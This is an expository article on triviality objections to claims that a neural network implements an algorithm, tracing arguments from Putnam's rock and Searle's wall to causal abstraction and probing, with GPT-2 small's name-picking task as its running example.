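# Triviality objections to claims that a network implements an algorithm

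## What it means to say that a system implements an algorithm

Researchers often claim that a trained neural network implements a particular algorithm, meaning that it reaches its outputs through a particular series of steps. In a standard example, a competent language model (a network that predicts how a text continues) completes "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests the proposal that a model does this by first working out whether the giver was named first or second and then choosing the other name. The triviality objection is that such a proposal is empty without a restriction on how the network's states may correspond to the algorithm's states. If any correspondence is allowed, one can always be built, case by case, under which almost any system implements almost any algorithm.

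The triviality objection predates the networks it is now applied to. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, mentions an early version from the 1970s by Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out that a bucket of water standing in the sun could, under a suitable sorting of its states, have the functional organisation of a human being. The best-known versions are by the American philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992. Both argued that if a rock or a wall runs every program, then running the right program cannot be what gives a creature a mind.

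### The same outputs and the same steps

A mathematical function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. Multiplication pairs 3 and 12 with 36, and anything that returns the right product for every pair of numbers computes it. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and one function usually has many algorithms. Shagrir mentions two for multiplication, successive addition and partial products. For 3 × 12, successive addition runs through 12, 24 and 36. The method of partial products splits 12 into 10 and 2, multiplies each by 3 to get 30 and 6, and adds the results.

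The two procedures give the same answers but have different intermediate values, so a fault can reveal which one a machine is using. Suppose a fault adds 1 to the running total after the second addition, so that 24 becomes 25. The machine that adds successively will now return 37. The machine that works by partial products never has a running total of 24, so this fault cannot occur in it, though others can. Running time can sometimes distinguish procedures too. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel 2024) gives the example of a laptop that sorts a list of *n* numbers. Selection sort and mergesort produce the same sorted list, but the time they take grows at different rates. Selection sort, which repeatedly looks for the smallest number left, takes time that grows as *n*². Mergesort, which sorts halves of the list and then merges them, takes time that grows as *n* log *n*. For a thousand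 numbers, that is roughly a million steps against ten thousand.

The name-picking task has more than one algorithm too. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and described a procedure with three steps: collect all the names, strike out every name that occurs more than once, and output the name that is left. Nothing in this procedure concerns order. On ordinary prompts it nevertheless gives the same answer as the name-order algorithm every time. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and that figure is equally good evidence for both procedures. (The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the same small model to examine the prompts it gets wrong.)

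A system computes a function if its outputs are right, and it implements an algorithm only if it also goes through the algorithm's steps. It is hard to say whether a system goes through those steps, because no machine contains a number such as 24 in any obvious form. It contains voltages or other physical states, and somebody has to specify which of them count as 24.

### Automata and the simple mapping account

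Philosophers usually discuss the problem using a simple abstract machine called a finite-state automaton. It has finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current input. A lamp with a push button is an example. It has two states, off and on, and the input at each step is either a press of the button or no press.

| Current state | Next state without a press | Next state with a press |
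|---|---|---|
| off | off | on |
| on | on | off |

The table defines the automaton completely, without reference to wires or bulbs, so very different objects could satisfy it. If someone presses the button at every step, only the right-hand column matters, and the automaton alternates between off and on. Much of the philosophical argument concerns simple automata of this sort, which take no input.

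In the 1960s, Putnam gave an early and influential account of what a physical system must do to implement an automaton, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later named the simple mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* states that there must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the automaton's states, and that the physical transitions must mirror the automaton's transitions. Suppose the mapping is *f* and the automaton's rule leads from state *m*₁ to state *m*₂. Then whenever the system is in a physical state *p*₁ with *f*(*p*₁) = *m*₁, it must go on to a physical state *p*₂ with *f*(*p*₂) = *m*₂. The mapping must allow many physical states to share one automaton state, because a lamp, for example, passes through countless slightly different physical conditions while it is on.

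The mapping for the lamp is the obvious one, but the encyclopedia also describes an odder case. A rock in the morning sun warms through four successive temperatures, *T*, *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. If we map *T* and *T*+2 to 0, and *T*+1 and *T*+3 to 1, the mapped states run 0, 1, 0, 1 as the rock warms, and both clauses hold. On the simple mapping account, the rock has implemented an alternating automaton, the same one the lamp implements when its button is pressed at every step.

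The account does not require states that share a label to have anything else in common. *T* and *T*+2 are grouped here only to make the mapping work, and philosophers call such a mapping gerrymandered. The account also covers only what the rock does on this one morning. In the evening, a rock at temperature *T* would cool instead of moving on to *T*+1, but the two clauses do not cover counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Most proposed repairs therefore either limit which groupings are acceptable or require the right behaviour in circumstances that did not arise. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates the second kind of repair with multiplication, where matching a single run of 3 × 3 = 9 is not enough because the mapping has to work repeatedly and for all inputs.

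### Networks as systems open to inspection

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A text or an image enters as one such list, and a series of layers transforms it. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed factors, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. Like the temperatures of the rock, the activations are the states that a mapping has to connect with an algorithm.

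*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an algorithm claim about a network into a "what", the algorithm itself, and a "where", the place in the network where the algorithm's variables have their values. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues filled in the "where" with attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. One group of heads detects the repeated name, another keeps later heads from attending to it, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. The full account includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. One of these groups, the backup heads, copies the right name to the output only when the researchers disable the heads that usually do so.

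Networks are easier to examine in detail than brains. A researcher can record every activation in a network, and can also intervene by setting any activation to a chosen value and letting the rest of the calculation run. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this with an imaginary neuroscience with unlimited access to the brain, and note that work on networks is limited only by computing resources.

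Full access to a network's activations does not end the dispute. Researchers can record every activation and test how the activations would change under interventions, but neither the records nor the experiments determine which mappings from activations to an algorithm's variables are legitimate. Many researchers now judge mappings by causal abstraction, which roughly requires that interventions on the network and the matching interventions on the algorithm have matching effects. This standard is far stricter than the simple mapping account, but researchers disagree about whether it is strict enough.

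### Triviality, non-uniqueness and the work of the decoder

Critics of algorithm claims have made three separate complaints, and people often run them together.

The most sweeping result is triviality, which means that under a given definition of implementation, almost every system implements almost every algorithm. Shagrir presents the argument as a short deduction. Every physical object has a structure-preserving mapping to every automaton, and implementation requires only such a mapping, so every physical object implements every automaton. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that some of the mappings do not exist or add requirements to the definition. The warming rock alone does not establish this conclusion, since it yields only one small automaton. Shagrir is willing to accept modest results of that kind, on which any object could perform some computation under certain circumstances.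 The problem arises when every object performs every computation, because then a rock and a laptop no longer differ in what they compute.

Non-uniqueness is weaker than triviality. It means that several incompatible algorithms fit the same system equally well, though not all algorithms do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a device that implements the logical operation AND or OR depending on who uses its output. Suppose a device's output wire has a high voltage only when both of its input wires do. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. If the labels are swapped, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which is OR. Both readings fit the voltages equally well. But no relabelling of the wires makes the device compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 for exactly two of the four possible pairs of inputs, because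 under any labelling this device gives 1 for either one pair or three. So a claim about which operation the device implements can be wrong, even though more than one such claim is right. Méloux and colleagues found this sort of ambiguity in small trained networks, where the competing readings were whole algorithms.

The objection that the decoder performs the computation concerns a single mapping, and it can succeed even where no rival algorithm fits. A decoder is any procedure that turns a system's states into the values of an algorithm's variables. For example, a decoder might read a sheet of paper with "3 × 12" written on it and return 36. Whatever numbers a person writes down, the decoder returns their product. Requiring correct results for all inputs does not rule this case out, because the paper and decoder together meet that requirement even though the paper does not multiply.

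The same worry arises for networks when researchers train probes, which are decoders that read some quantity off the activations. A powerful enough probe may memorise the answers, in which case its success is not evidence that the network computed them. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be, and they argue that the same problem arises when researchers train a mapping to use in interventions. A flexible enough mapping may supply the structure that the researchers then attribute to the network.

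### What algorithm claims are for

Claims that a model implements an algorithm are useful largely because they help predict what the model will do. The two procedures for picking a name agree on ordinary prompts but give different results on "John and Mary went to the store. Mary looked tired. John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so the procedure that strikes out repeated names has nothing left to output. A procedure that depends only on whether the giver was named first or second still outputs "Mary". Someone who knew which of the two a model implements could predict where it will go wrong without trying every sentence. Wang and colleagues list such prediction among the purposes of their research, along with finding and repairing a model's errors.

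Triviality would remove this benefit. Curtis-Trudel imagines a robot that implements every path-finding algorithm at once. Saying that it implements a particular one then gives no reason to expect it to take one path through an obstacle course rather than another, and whichever path it takes, some algorithm will fit it afterwards. Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to accept a very permissive definition of implementation, because they think any mapping that passes the causal test gives a researcher some control over the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. To explain much, they hold, the mapping should pick out states that the network itself relies on when it processes new inputs.

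Algorithm claims can also be used to control a model. If certain activations stand for the order of the names, then changing them should switch the model's answer from "Mary" to "John", and an engineer could hope to correct a harmful behaviour in the same way. The stakes are highest when the claims are used to assess safety. Wang and colleagues cite the argument that safe deployment of advanced systems depends on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. A model can give acceptable answers in every test and still reach them by steps that lead to bad answers elsewhere, so a safety assessor may want to know the steps. An algorithm claim can help the assessor only if the method used to establish it would have given a different result for a model that worked differently.

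## Putnam's rock and the claim that any object runs any automaton

In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offers a proof that every ordinary open system (his term) implements every finite-state automaton. Ordinary objects such as rocks, walls and brains are open systems because outside influences can reach them. If the theorem is correct, two models cannot differ in the algorithms they implement, so no method could detect a difference.

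### The theory Putnam wanted to refute

Putnam's target was functionalism, a theory of the mind that he had invented. *The rise and fall of computational functionalism* (Shagrir, 2005) traces it to papers that Putnam wrote between 1960 and 1967. Functionalists hold that a mental state, such as a belief, is a state of the program that a brain runs, just as a step in a calculation is a state of the program that a computer runs. Ian Hacking, reviewing the 1988 book in the London Review of Books, explained the idea with tax software. Two makes of computer go through different electrical events, and a clerk with a pencil does something different again, but one abstract description covers every correct way of working out the tax due. Putnam had thought that psychology describes people at this abstract level, so that creatures with very different bodies could share a mental state.

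Chalmers (1996) points out in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that if every object runs every automaton, functionalists must either grant that a rock has a mind or give up their theory. Hemmo and Shenker (2022) point out in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* that brains raise a problem too, since a single brain would run many different automata at once and a functionalist would apparently have to credit it with many minds.

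Putnam gave up functionalism. The book has other arguments against it, including one that the meaning of a word depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and so cannot be a state of a program in the head. The theorem applies more widely than these arguments, to any claim that a physical thing carries out a computation. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015), for instance, treats the theorem as a challenge to the whole field of computing with unusual physical systems.

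Putnam had already remarked in 1967, in a passage Shagrir quotes, that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. That remark implies only that each object implements at least one automaton, whereas his 1988 theorem implies that each object implements all of them.

### Two premises about physics

Putnam proves the theorem for automata that take no input. His proof relies on two physical premises, which Chrisley quotes in full in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*.

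According to the principle of noncyclical behaviour, an ordinary object is in a different total state at every moment. A total state, which Putnam calls "maximal", is the object's physical condition specified in perfect detail. A rock may have the same temperature at 12:01 and 12:05, but Putnam argues that its total state will differ because signals reach it from natural clocks, such as the solar system or decaying radioactive atoms, and nothing can shield it from all of them. He presents the principle as something that happens to be true of ordinary objects, not as a law of nature. He uses it in his proof to ensure that no physical state needs two labels.

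According to the principle of continuity, electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary continuously through space, except perhaps at scattered points such as those that particles occupy. Putnam uses this premise to argue that each of the object's states causes the next one rather than just preceding it.

### Building the mapping

Suppose we want a rock to implement the alternating automaton, whose two states we now call A and B, during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Starting from A, the automaton runs through ABABABA over seven steps.

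Putnam first divides the period into seven one-minute intervals. Each interval includes its starting moment but not its end, so every moment of the period falls in exactly one interval. The rock passes through many total states during the first minute, and Putnam collects them all into one set, *s*₁. The total states of the second minute form the set *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. Since the rock never returns to an earlier total state, no two sets overlap.

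He then writes the automaton's run beside the list and labels each set with the automaton's state at that point in the run. The last column of the table gives the labels for another automaton, which cycles through three states.

| Minute beginning | Rock's state | Alternating automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | *s*₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | *s*₃ | A | C |
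| 12:03 | *s*₄ | B | A |
| 12:04 | *s*₅ | A | B |
| 12:05 | *s*₆ | B | C |
| 12:06 | *s*₇ | A | A |

For the alternating automaton, the finished mapping is

A = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇
B = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

Philosophers call A and B disjunctive states because each is a string of alternatives joined by "or". The rock is in A if its condition belongs to any of the four sets on the first line.

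Whenever the rock leaves an A state (*s*₁ to *s*₂, *s*₃ to *s*₄, *s*₅ to *s*₆), it enters a B state, and whenever it leaves a B state (*s*₂ to *s*₃, *s*₄ to *s*₅, *s*₆ to *s*₇), it enters an A state. Every transition agrees with the automaton's rule, so by the simple mapping account the rock has implemented the automaton.

The procedure does not depend on the choice of automaton. For the three-state automaton, we define A as *s*₁ or *s*₄ or *s*₇, B as *s*₂ or *s*₅, and C as *s*₃ or *s*₆. A longer run needs more intervals, but we can divide the same seven minutes into as many as we need, because the rock's total state is always changing and the intervals can be as short as we like. An automaton that describes a whole laptop has an enormous number of states, but any finite run of it is a list of states that we can match to the rock's history in the same way.

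The rock does not have to behave differently to run a different automaton. Hemmo and Shenker take an object that passes through eight physical states and label the same sequence of states in two ways, to get 10101010 and 11110000. No two-state automaton without input could produce the second string, since 1 is followed sometimes by 1 and sometimes by 0. A five-state automaton could, if four of its states stand for 1 and the fifth, which leads back to itself, stands for 0.

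### Whether one state causes the next

An obvious reply is that the labels match, but being in A does not cause the rock to go into B. Chrisley illustrates why this matters with an on-screen animation of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The pictures go through the right states in the right order, yet we would say that the screen only depicts the machine, because the picture of one state does not produce the picture of the next.

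Putnam saw the need for a causal link and tried to prove that there is one. A is a disjunctive state, so someone who knows only that the rock is in A does not know whether it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and cannot work out what it will do next. Putnam therefore adds information about the condition of the fields at the rock's surface at that moment. He asks us to imagine a hybrid rock with the interior it had at 11 o'clock and the surface it had at 12 o'clock. Signals from the natural clocks leave a sort of image on the surface and inside it, so the hybrid would show 12 on its surface and 11 immediately underneath. The fields would then be discontinuous along the entire surface, which the principle of continuity forbids. So only one of the rock's interior conditions fits any given surface condition. A being with unlimited mathematical ability could infer the rock's exact total state from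 its surface and calculate that it would move into B.

Chalmers found a gap in the calculation as Putnam worded it. To predict what the rock does in the next minute, the calculating being also uses the conditions at the rock's surface during that minute. Those conditions include everything that might disturb the rock, so the being is given part of what it was supposed to predict. For one state to cause the next, the rock's present state and the laws of nature would have to determine which state follows.

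Putnam defended his notion of a causal connection as the one that mathematical physics uses, but admitted that it is in some ways less reasonable than the everyday notion. In his example, the only two possibilities are that Smith drops a stone on a glass while his face twitches, or that he does neither. One can therefore infer from the twitch alone that the glass will break, and the equations of physics contain nothing to distinguish this connection from the one between the stone and the glass. Chrisley answers that a notion of causation that cannot separate the stone from the twitch is not really a notion of causation. On his view, Putnam has shown at most that computation is as widespread as causation.

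### Adding inputs and outputs

Putnam limits his claim that every object implements every automaton to automata without inputs and outputs, whereas most computers have both. He could label the rock's inner states as he liked, but inputs and outputs usually can't be labelled so freely, because we have a fair idea in advance of what counts as pressing a key or printing a character. Chrisley imagines an automaton whose output is a character on a video display. His office wall cannot implement it, because no change in the wall would affect the display. One could avoid this result by counting whatever happens at the wall's surface as its output, but then we would learn nothing about what to expect from a prediction that the wall will produce a certain output.

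Putnam concludes that, for these automata, any object with the right inputs and outputs also has the right inner states. He describes a device that receives the string 111111 at 12:00 and prints 11 at 12:07. Suppose that some abstract machine would have done the same by going through a certain series of states. The device was in some physical state during each of the seven minutes, and we can label those states with the machine's states by the method used for the rock. The device therefore implements that machine, as well as every other machine that would have turned 111111 into 11 in the same time.

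Suppose that a sealed box receives 3 and 12 and prints 36 after passing through the physical states *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. The box has multiplied by successive addition if we label these states "12", "24" and "36", and by partial products if we label them "30", "30 and 6" and "36". Both labellings satisfy the simple mapping account, and we could not choose between them by opening the box, because any states we found inside could carry either set of labels. If the account were right, there would be no distinction between computing a function and implementing a particular algorithm for it. A language model that picks the right name would, just by doing so, be following every procedure that picks the same name.

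Chalmers gives a more extreme case with two automata. The first outputs zero whatever it receives. The second exhaustively checks whether the number it receives is prime, then outputs zero either way. Their outputs never differ, so on Putnam's argument anything that implements the first also implements the second.

Putnam wanted to use this result against functionalism. Behaviourists hold that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had offered their theory as an improvement because it takes account of what happens between the stimulus and the response. If any system with the right behaviour automatically has the right inner organisation, that improvement is lost, and functionalism, in Putnam's words, "would imply behaviorism". Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes the general form of the threat as a dilemma in which a functional description either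 applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

Chrisley doubts that Putnam would reach behaviourism even if the original theorem were sound. If a program that calculates spacecraft paths runs three times, a table of the three inputs and their results would have given the same answers. The proof makes the program and the table equivalent over those runs, but only the program would return a path for a fourth input. What Putnam calls behaving as if one had a certain organisation is behaviour between 12:00 and 12:07, whereas behaviourists are interested in dispositions to behave, which also cover inputs that never arrived.

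### How well the premises hold up

Chrisley mainly attacks the principle of noncyclical behaviour. A clock's signals will keep an object from repeating a state only if the object's state records how many signals have arrived, or if each signal is distinctively marked with the time it was sent. Many objects can record only a small number of signals. An electronic flip-flop that switches between two states at each tick of a clock returns to its original state after two ticks, and no unambiguous labelling of its two states could yield an automaton with three. The signals may also fail to leave a distinctive mark, since they can decay or become distorted, and signals from two clocks might cancel out at an object halfway between them. Putnam could guarantee the principle by counting the time as part of the object's state, but then the principle would be true by definition and he would have had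 no reason to appeal to clocks.

These objections show that Putnam has not proved the principle for every object, but they probably exempt few objects from the theorem. A real flip-flop warms up and wears out, so its total physical state may never repeat even though its two working positions do. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument and notes that the theorem would still be strong if it held only for objects that never repeat a state.

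In a 2008 book, as Hensel and Miłkowski (2014) report in their review, the philosopher Jeff Buechner argues that if the principle is a law of nature, it either covers only a small fraction of ordinary open systems, perhaps leaving out the brain, or contradicts mathematical facts about classical mechanics. If it is not a law, he argues, it cannot support claims about situations that never arise, such as the one with the hybrid rock. This second objection weakens Putnam's argument for a causal link but does not affect the labelling of the seven minutes.

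Putnam acknowledged that the principle of continuity belongs to classical physics, and Chrisley questions whether a philosophical conclusion should rest on a theory that ignores the quantum nature of matter. Later arguments do without the principle. Hemmo and Shenker derive their version from statistical mechanics, which relates the exact condition of a system to coarser descriptions such as its volume, and they hold that it works in both classical and quantum physics. There are infinitely many ways to sort a system's exact conditions into groups, and they say nothing in physics makes one of them the correct one. But the result they call uncontroversial is only that some sufficiently complex systems carry out more than one computation at once. This result, non-uniqueness, is much weaker than Putnam's conclusion that any object runs any automaton.

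Curtis-Trudel presents a still more general argument, which assumes only that an object passes through infinitely many microscopic states in any period. We can sort these states into as many kinds as the automaton has states, pair each kind with a different automaton state, and define one kind as leading to another exactly when the paired automaton states do. The result must match the automaton because we copied its transitions. But unless we also choose the kinds to fit the object's history, the object may never make the transitions we defined. Putnam's construction is better in this respect because he takes the order of the states from what the rock actually did and chooses only the labels.

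Even if both of Putnam's premises are false as general principles, an object with enough distinct states in its history can still be matched to a run of the automaton. Some critics therefore object that the disjunctive states are gerrymandered. Chalmers does not think this objection can be made precise, because he sees no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states. He rejects outright the complaint that Putnam's states change their meaning from minute to minute. Putnam uses the clock to pick out which conditions belong to A, but the set then stays fixed, so whether the rock is in A at a given moment depends only on its condition at that moment.

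### One run and the rest of the table

Chalmers thinks the real weakness in Putnam's proof is how it treats transitions between states. The simple mapping account requires that whenever the system is in a state labelled A, it goes on to a state labelled B. The proof succeeds if "whenever" covers only the occasions between 12:00 and 12:07 on which the rock was in such a state. But Chalmers thinks implementation requires the transition to hold on every occasion on which the rock might be in such a state, however it got there.

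On the stronger reading, even the transitions the rock did make are in doubt. Suppose a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. The rock was in *s*₃, and therefore in A, until that moment. In the shade it would have entered a slightly cooler condition that belongs to none of the seven sets, so it would not have gone into B. Putnam chose his sets to fit the conditions of those seven minutes, and his proof does not show what the rock would do under other conditions. A lamp is different, because pressing its button turns it on in sun or shade.

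Putnam's method also has a problem with transitions that the rock never made. Suppose an automaton has rules for A and B and also a rule that C leads to D, but the run consists only of A and B. Putnam's method then assigns no physical state to C. We could pick some condition that the rock was never in and call it C. The rule would then be vacuously true of the rock, because the rock was never in C, but we would have no reason to think that a rock put into that condition would go on to D.

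With inputs, a single run leaves many more rules unused. The lamp's automaton has four rules, and a run with a press at every step uses only two of them. A rock labeled to match that run has nothing corresponding to the other two. Chalmers, who credits the point to Joseph O'Rourke, says that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, meaning the list of states in one run. Any system that implements the alternating automaton and starts in A will produce ABABABA, but other systems can produce it too.

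Putnam anticipated this kind of objection. He replied that we can say what would have happened if the rock had not been in A only by deciding which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one, and that similarity between possible situations is an even vaguer notion than implementation. Chalmers's requirement avoids this difficulty because the system must make the same transition in all, or at least most, situations where it is in A, so we don't have to decide which situation is most similar. The law of gravity likewise has to hold for any two bodies, not just for one pair between 12:00 and 12:07. Chrisley adds that Putnam's own account of causation relies on a system's possible histories, so Putnam is poorly placed to object when others appeal to possibilities.

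Putnam's mapping also can't predict what the rock will do. It assigns the rock's conditions to automaton states only up to 12:07. If the automaton is due to be in B for the next minute, we have to wait to see what condition the rock gets into and then add that condition to the list for B. The statement that the rock will be in B therefore can't turn out false, and it gives us no information about the rock. By contrast, a prediction that a lamp will come on at the next press can be wrong. Chalmers's stronger requirement defeats Putnam's original proof, but Chalmers also showed that, for automata without input, any object containing a reliable clock and a dial would meet that requirement.

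## Searle's wall and the role of the observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) told a meeting of American philosophers that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor. He used the example again in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Searle asserted this without a proof like the one Putnam had offered about rocks. He thought this result was less important than his claim that computation is not a physical property of anything, because a thing computes only relative to somebody who treats its states as symbols.

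In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, Searle imagined a person who follows a program's rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He assumed at the time that there is a plain fact about which program a person or machine is running. In the 1990 lecture he withdrew that assumption and said he should have seen the problem ten years earlier.

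### The wall and the pail of water

Searle starts from the idea, which his opponents admired, that a program can run on almost any material. They had described computers made of water pipes, of trained pigeons, and of cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer only needs states that we can label 0 and 1, with the right changes between them. Searle argues that we can put labels like these on anything, so the textbook definition makes everything a computer.

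The claim about WordStar goes further, and Searle's wording of it changed. In the lecture he says that for any program there is some sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. Taken literally, this is harmless, because a computer running WordStar is such an object. In the 1992 book, in a passage that Shagrir quotes, he says that any sufficiently complex object implements any program, which is the version his argument about the wall requires. Shagrir also finds the argument loose because Searle hardly explains what he means by implementation, beyond a match between the movements of the molecules and the structure of the program, and does not prove that the match exists.

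The philosopher Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996. As Shagrir describes it, Copeland considers a register machine, a simple computer that keeps numbers in separate stores called registers, and asks for a labelling scheme under which some object runs the machine's program. Such a scheme always exists if the object has enough distinguishable parts and a register may occupy different parts at different times. Suppose the program multiplies 3 by 12 by repeated addition, so that one register must hold 12, then 24, then 36. We label the present condition of one patch of plaster "12", the condition of another patch at the next moment "24", and the condition of a third patch at the moment after that "36". If the program also needs a counter, we find three more patches. Because this method labels separate parts, rather than the whole object at each moment as Putnam does with a rock, it can imitate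 a machine with many memory stores.

Ian Hinckfuss raised an earlier example, a pail of water in the sun, in discussion at a philosophy conference in 1978, and William Lycan published it in 1981. The pail contains convection currents, breeding bacteria and an enormous number of moving molecules, and this activity might be complex enough to match the program of a human mind for a short time. Lycan treated the match as a coincidence that could happen. Shagrir presents it as something we can get by sorting the water's states suitably, which makes the pail the same sort of case as the wall. The difference matters because the coincidence may never occur in a real pail, but someone free to choose how to label the states can get a match without relying on chance.

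### What Searle conceded and what he kept

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, and he mentioned unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali that pointed towards one. Their definitions would require, for example, causal relations among the program's states and a mechanism that people can program and control.

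Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation would not affect his point about observers. We can measure an object's mass without asking how anyone uses it, but nothing about a voltage makes it a 1. He compared computers with chairs. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would function as chairs only for someone who used or regarded them that way. Some of his opponents granted that whether a circuit multiplies 6 by 8 depends on an observer, but maintained that it really manipulates 0s and 1s. Searle answered that the 0s and 1s depend on an interpreter for the same reason.

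Searle allows that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched the running of vi, a text editor. He denies only that we would then have discovered his brain running vi, because a pattern counts as running a program only if someone interprets it that way.

This concession matters a good deal for neural networks. Engineers have already settled how the voltages in a chip stand for numbers, and nobody disputes that a certain activation is 0.7. People dispute whether the activations in turn stand for something like a running total of 24. A researcher who says that the activations follow the steps of successive addition is reporting a pattern, and Searle agrees that people can discover patterns. So his point about observers doesn't refute most claims that a network implements an algorithm, though he would want them reworded. Those claims become trivial only if patterns are so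 plentiful that the activations also follow the steps of every other algorithm, and Searle was prepared to give up that part of his argument.

He also asks what a program explains. We say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the machine is running the text editor vi and not emacs. Searle thinks this sort of explanation has two sources. Someone who knows that a pattern exists can predict its later stages from its earlier ones, and if a person programmed the machine, we can also appeal to what the programmer intended. With a trained network we have only the prediction, because training set the weights and nobody wrote the steps down. Searle also warns about inferring a program from behaviour, since a word processor reproduces what a typewriter does, but nobody concludes that typewriters run word-processing software.

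### Accounts that require representation

Several philosophers answer Searle by adding a requirement to the mapping, mostly to explain why a laptop computes and a wall doesn't. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* argues that philosophers have confused the problem of what it takes to implement a computation with the problem of what distinguishes systems that compute from systems that don't. People generally agree that a trained network computes but disagree about its intermediate steps, so an account that rules out the wall may not help settle that disagreement.

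According to semantic accounts, a system computes only if its states represent something. Shagrir holds that implementing a formal structure is necessary for computing but not sufficient, since rocks, stomachs and hurricanes all implement some formal structure and do not compute. He also uses representation to choose among the structures that a single device implements. The device that can be read as either AND or OR would compute whichever operation fits what its voltages represent. Mark Sprevak calls the requirement that states represent something the received view. Dewhurst reports that Sprevak means representation in a very thin sense, in which a state refers to something or is about it, and no thinking creature need be involved.

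Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, argues that some computation does not need representation. On his view, a system implements a model if the model describes it accurately, so the system must have whatever states the model mentions. His model of a simple lift has states such as "door open, first floor". Only something that has a door and travels between floors can implement this model, so Searle's wall cannot. The lift's states, however, need not represent anything.

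Other models are specified in terms of numbers. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers divides the larger by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. Starting from 115 and 20, the remainders are 15, 5 and 0, so the answer is 5. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines that respond to the numerals "115" and "20" by writing "15". One belongs to a society that counts in base 10 and the other to one that counts in base 13, where the three numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18. Dividing 187 by 26 leaves 5, so the second machine has written the wrong remainder and is not carrying out Euclid's method, even though its physical duplicate is.

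In this example the two societies supply the meanings. People do the same for the inputs and outputs of a language model, where "36" stands for thirty-six because readers count in base 10. But nobody uses the activations in the middle of the network as numerals. Suppose researchers disagree about whether a middle state stands for 24 or for 30 and 6. On a semantic account, the answer depends on what the state represents, so they need a theory of how a state that nobody reads comes to represent one and not the other. Philosophers have not agreed on such a theory. If the researchers instead say that a state represents 24 whenever some decoder can get 24 out of it, the semantic requirement adds nothing to the mapping.

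Dewhurst concludes that anyone who wants an objective account of computation should reject the received view. On Rescorla's account, a drinks machine needs real coins and real cans, but its inner states can be anything that plays the right role between them. Rescorla acknowledges that, for such inner states, his theory has to borrow restrictions from others, such as a ban on gerrymandered groupings, and that nobody has definitively answered every worry about triviality. The middle layers of a network are much more like these inner states than like a lift door.

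### Accounts that require a mechanism

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, identifies computational states by their functional properties, which can be specified without saying what the states are about. On this mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism that has the function of computing, roughly as a heart has the function of pumping blood. A wall holds up a roof, but no part of it has the function of running WordStar. Mechanists can also hope to answer Searle's point about observers by showing that computing, like his own example of the heart's pumping, does not depend on us.

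In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst argues that we can tell a machine's digits apart without settling what they represent. We could then describe the AND/OR device fully in terms of high and low voltages and treat the names "AND" and "OR" as optional.

Disagreements about which physical states belong together are harder to deal with. Suppose a device has low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in all other cases. If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If middle and high both count as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is, so the device computes OR. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) discusses the ambiguity that comes from grouping physical states differently, and considers how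 a system's functions could resolve it. For instance, if the next component in a machine responds only to high voltages, it is reasonable to say the device serves as an AND gate there.

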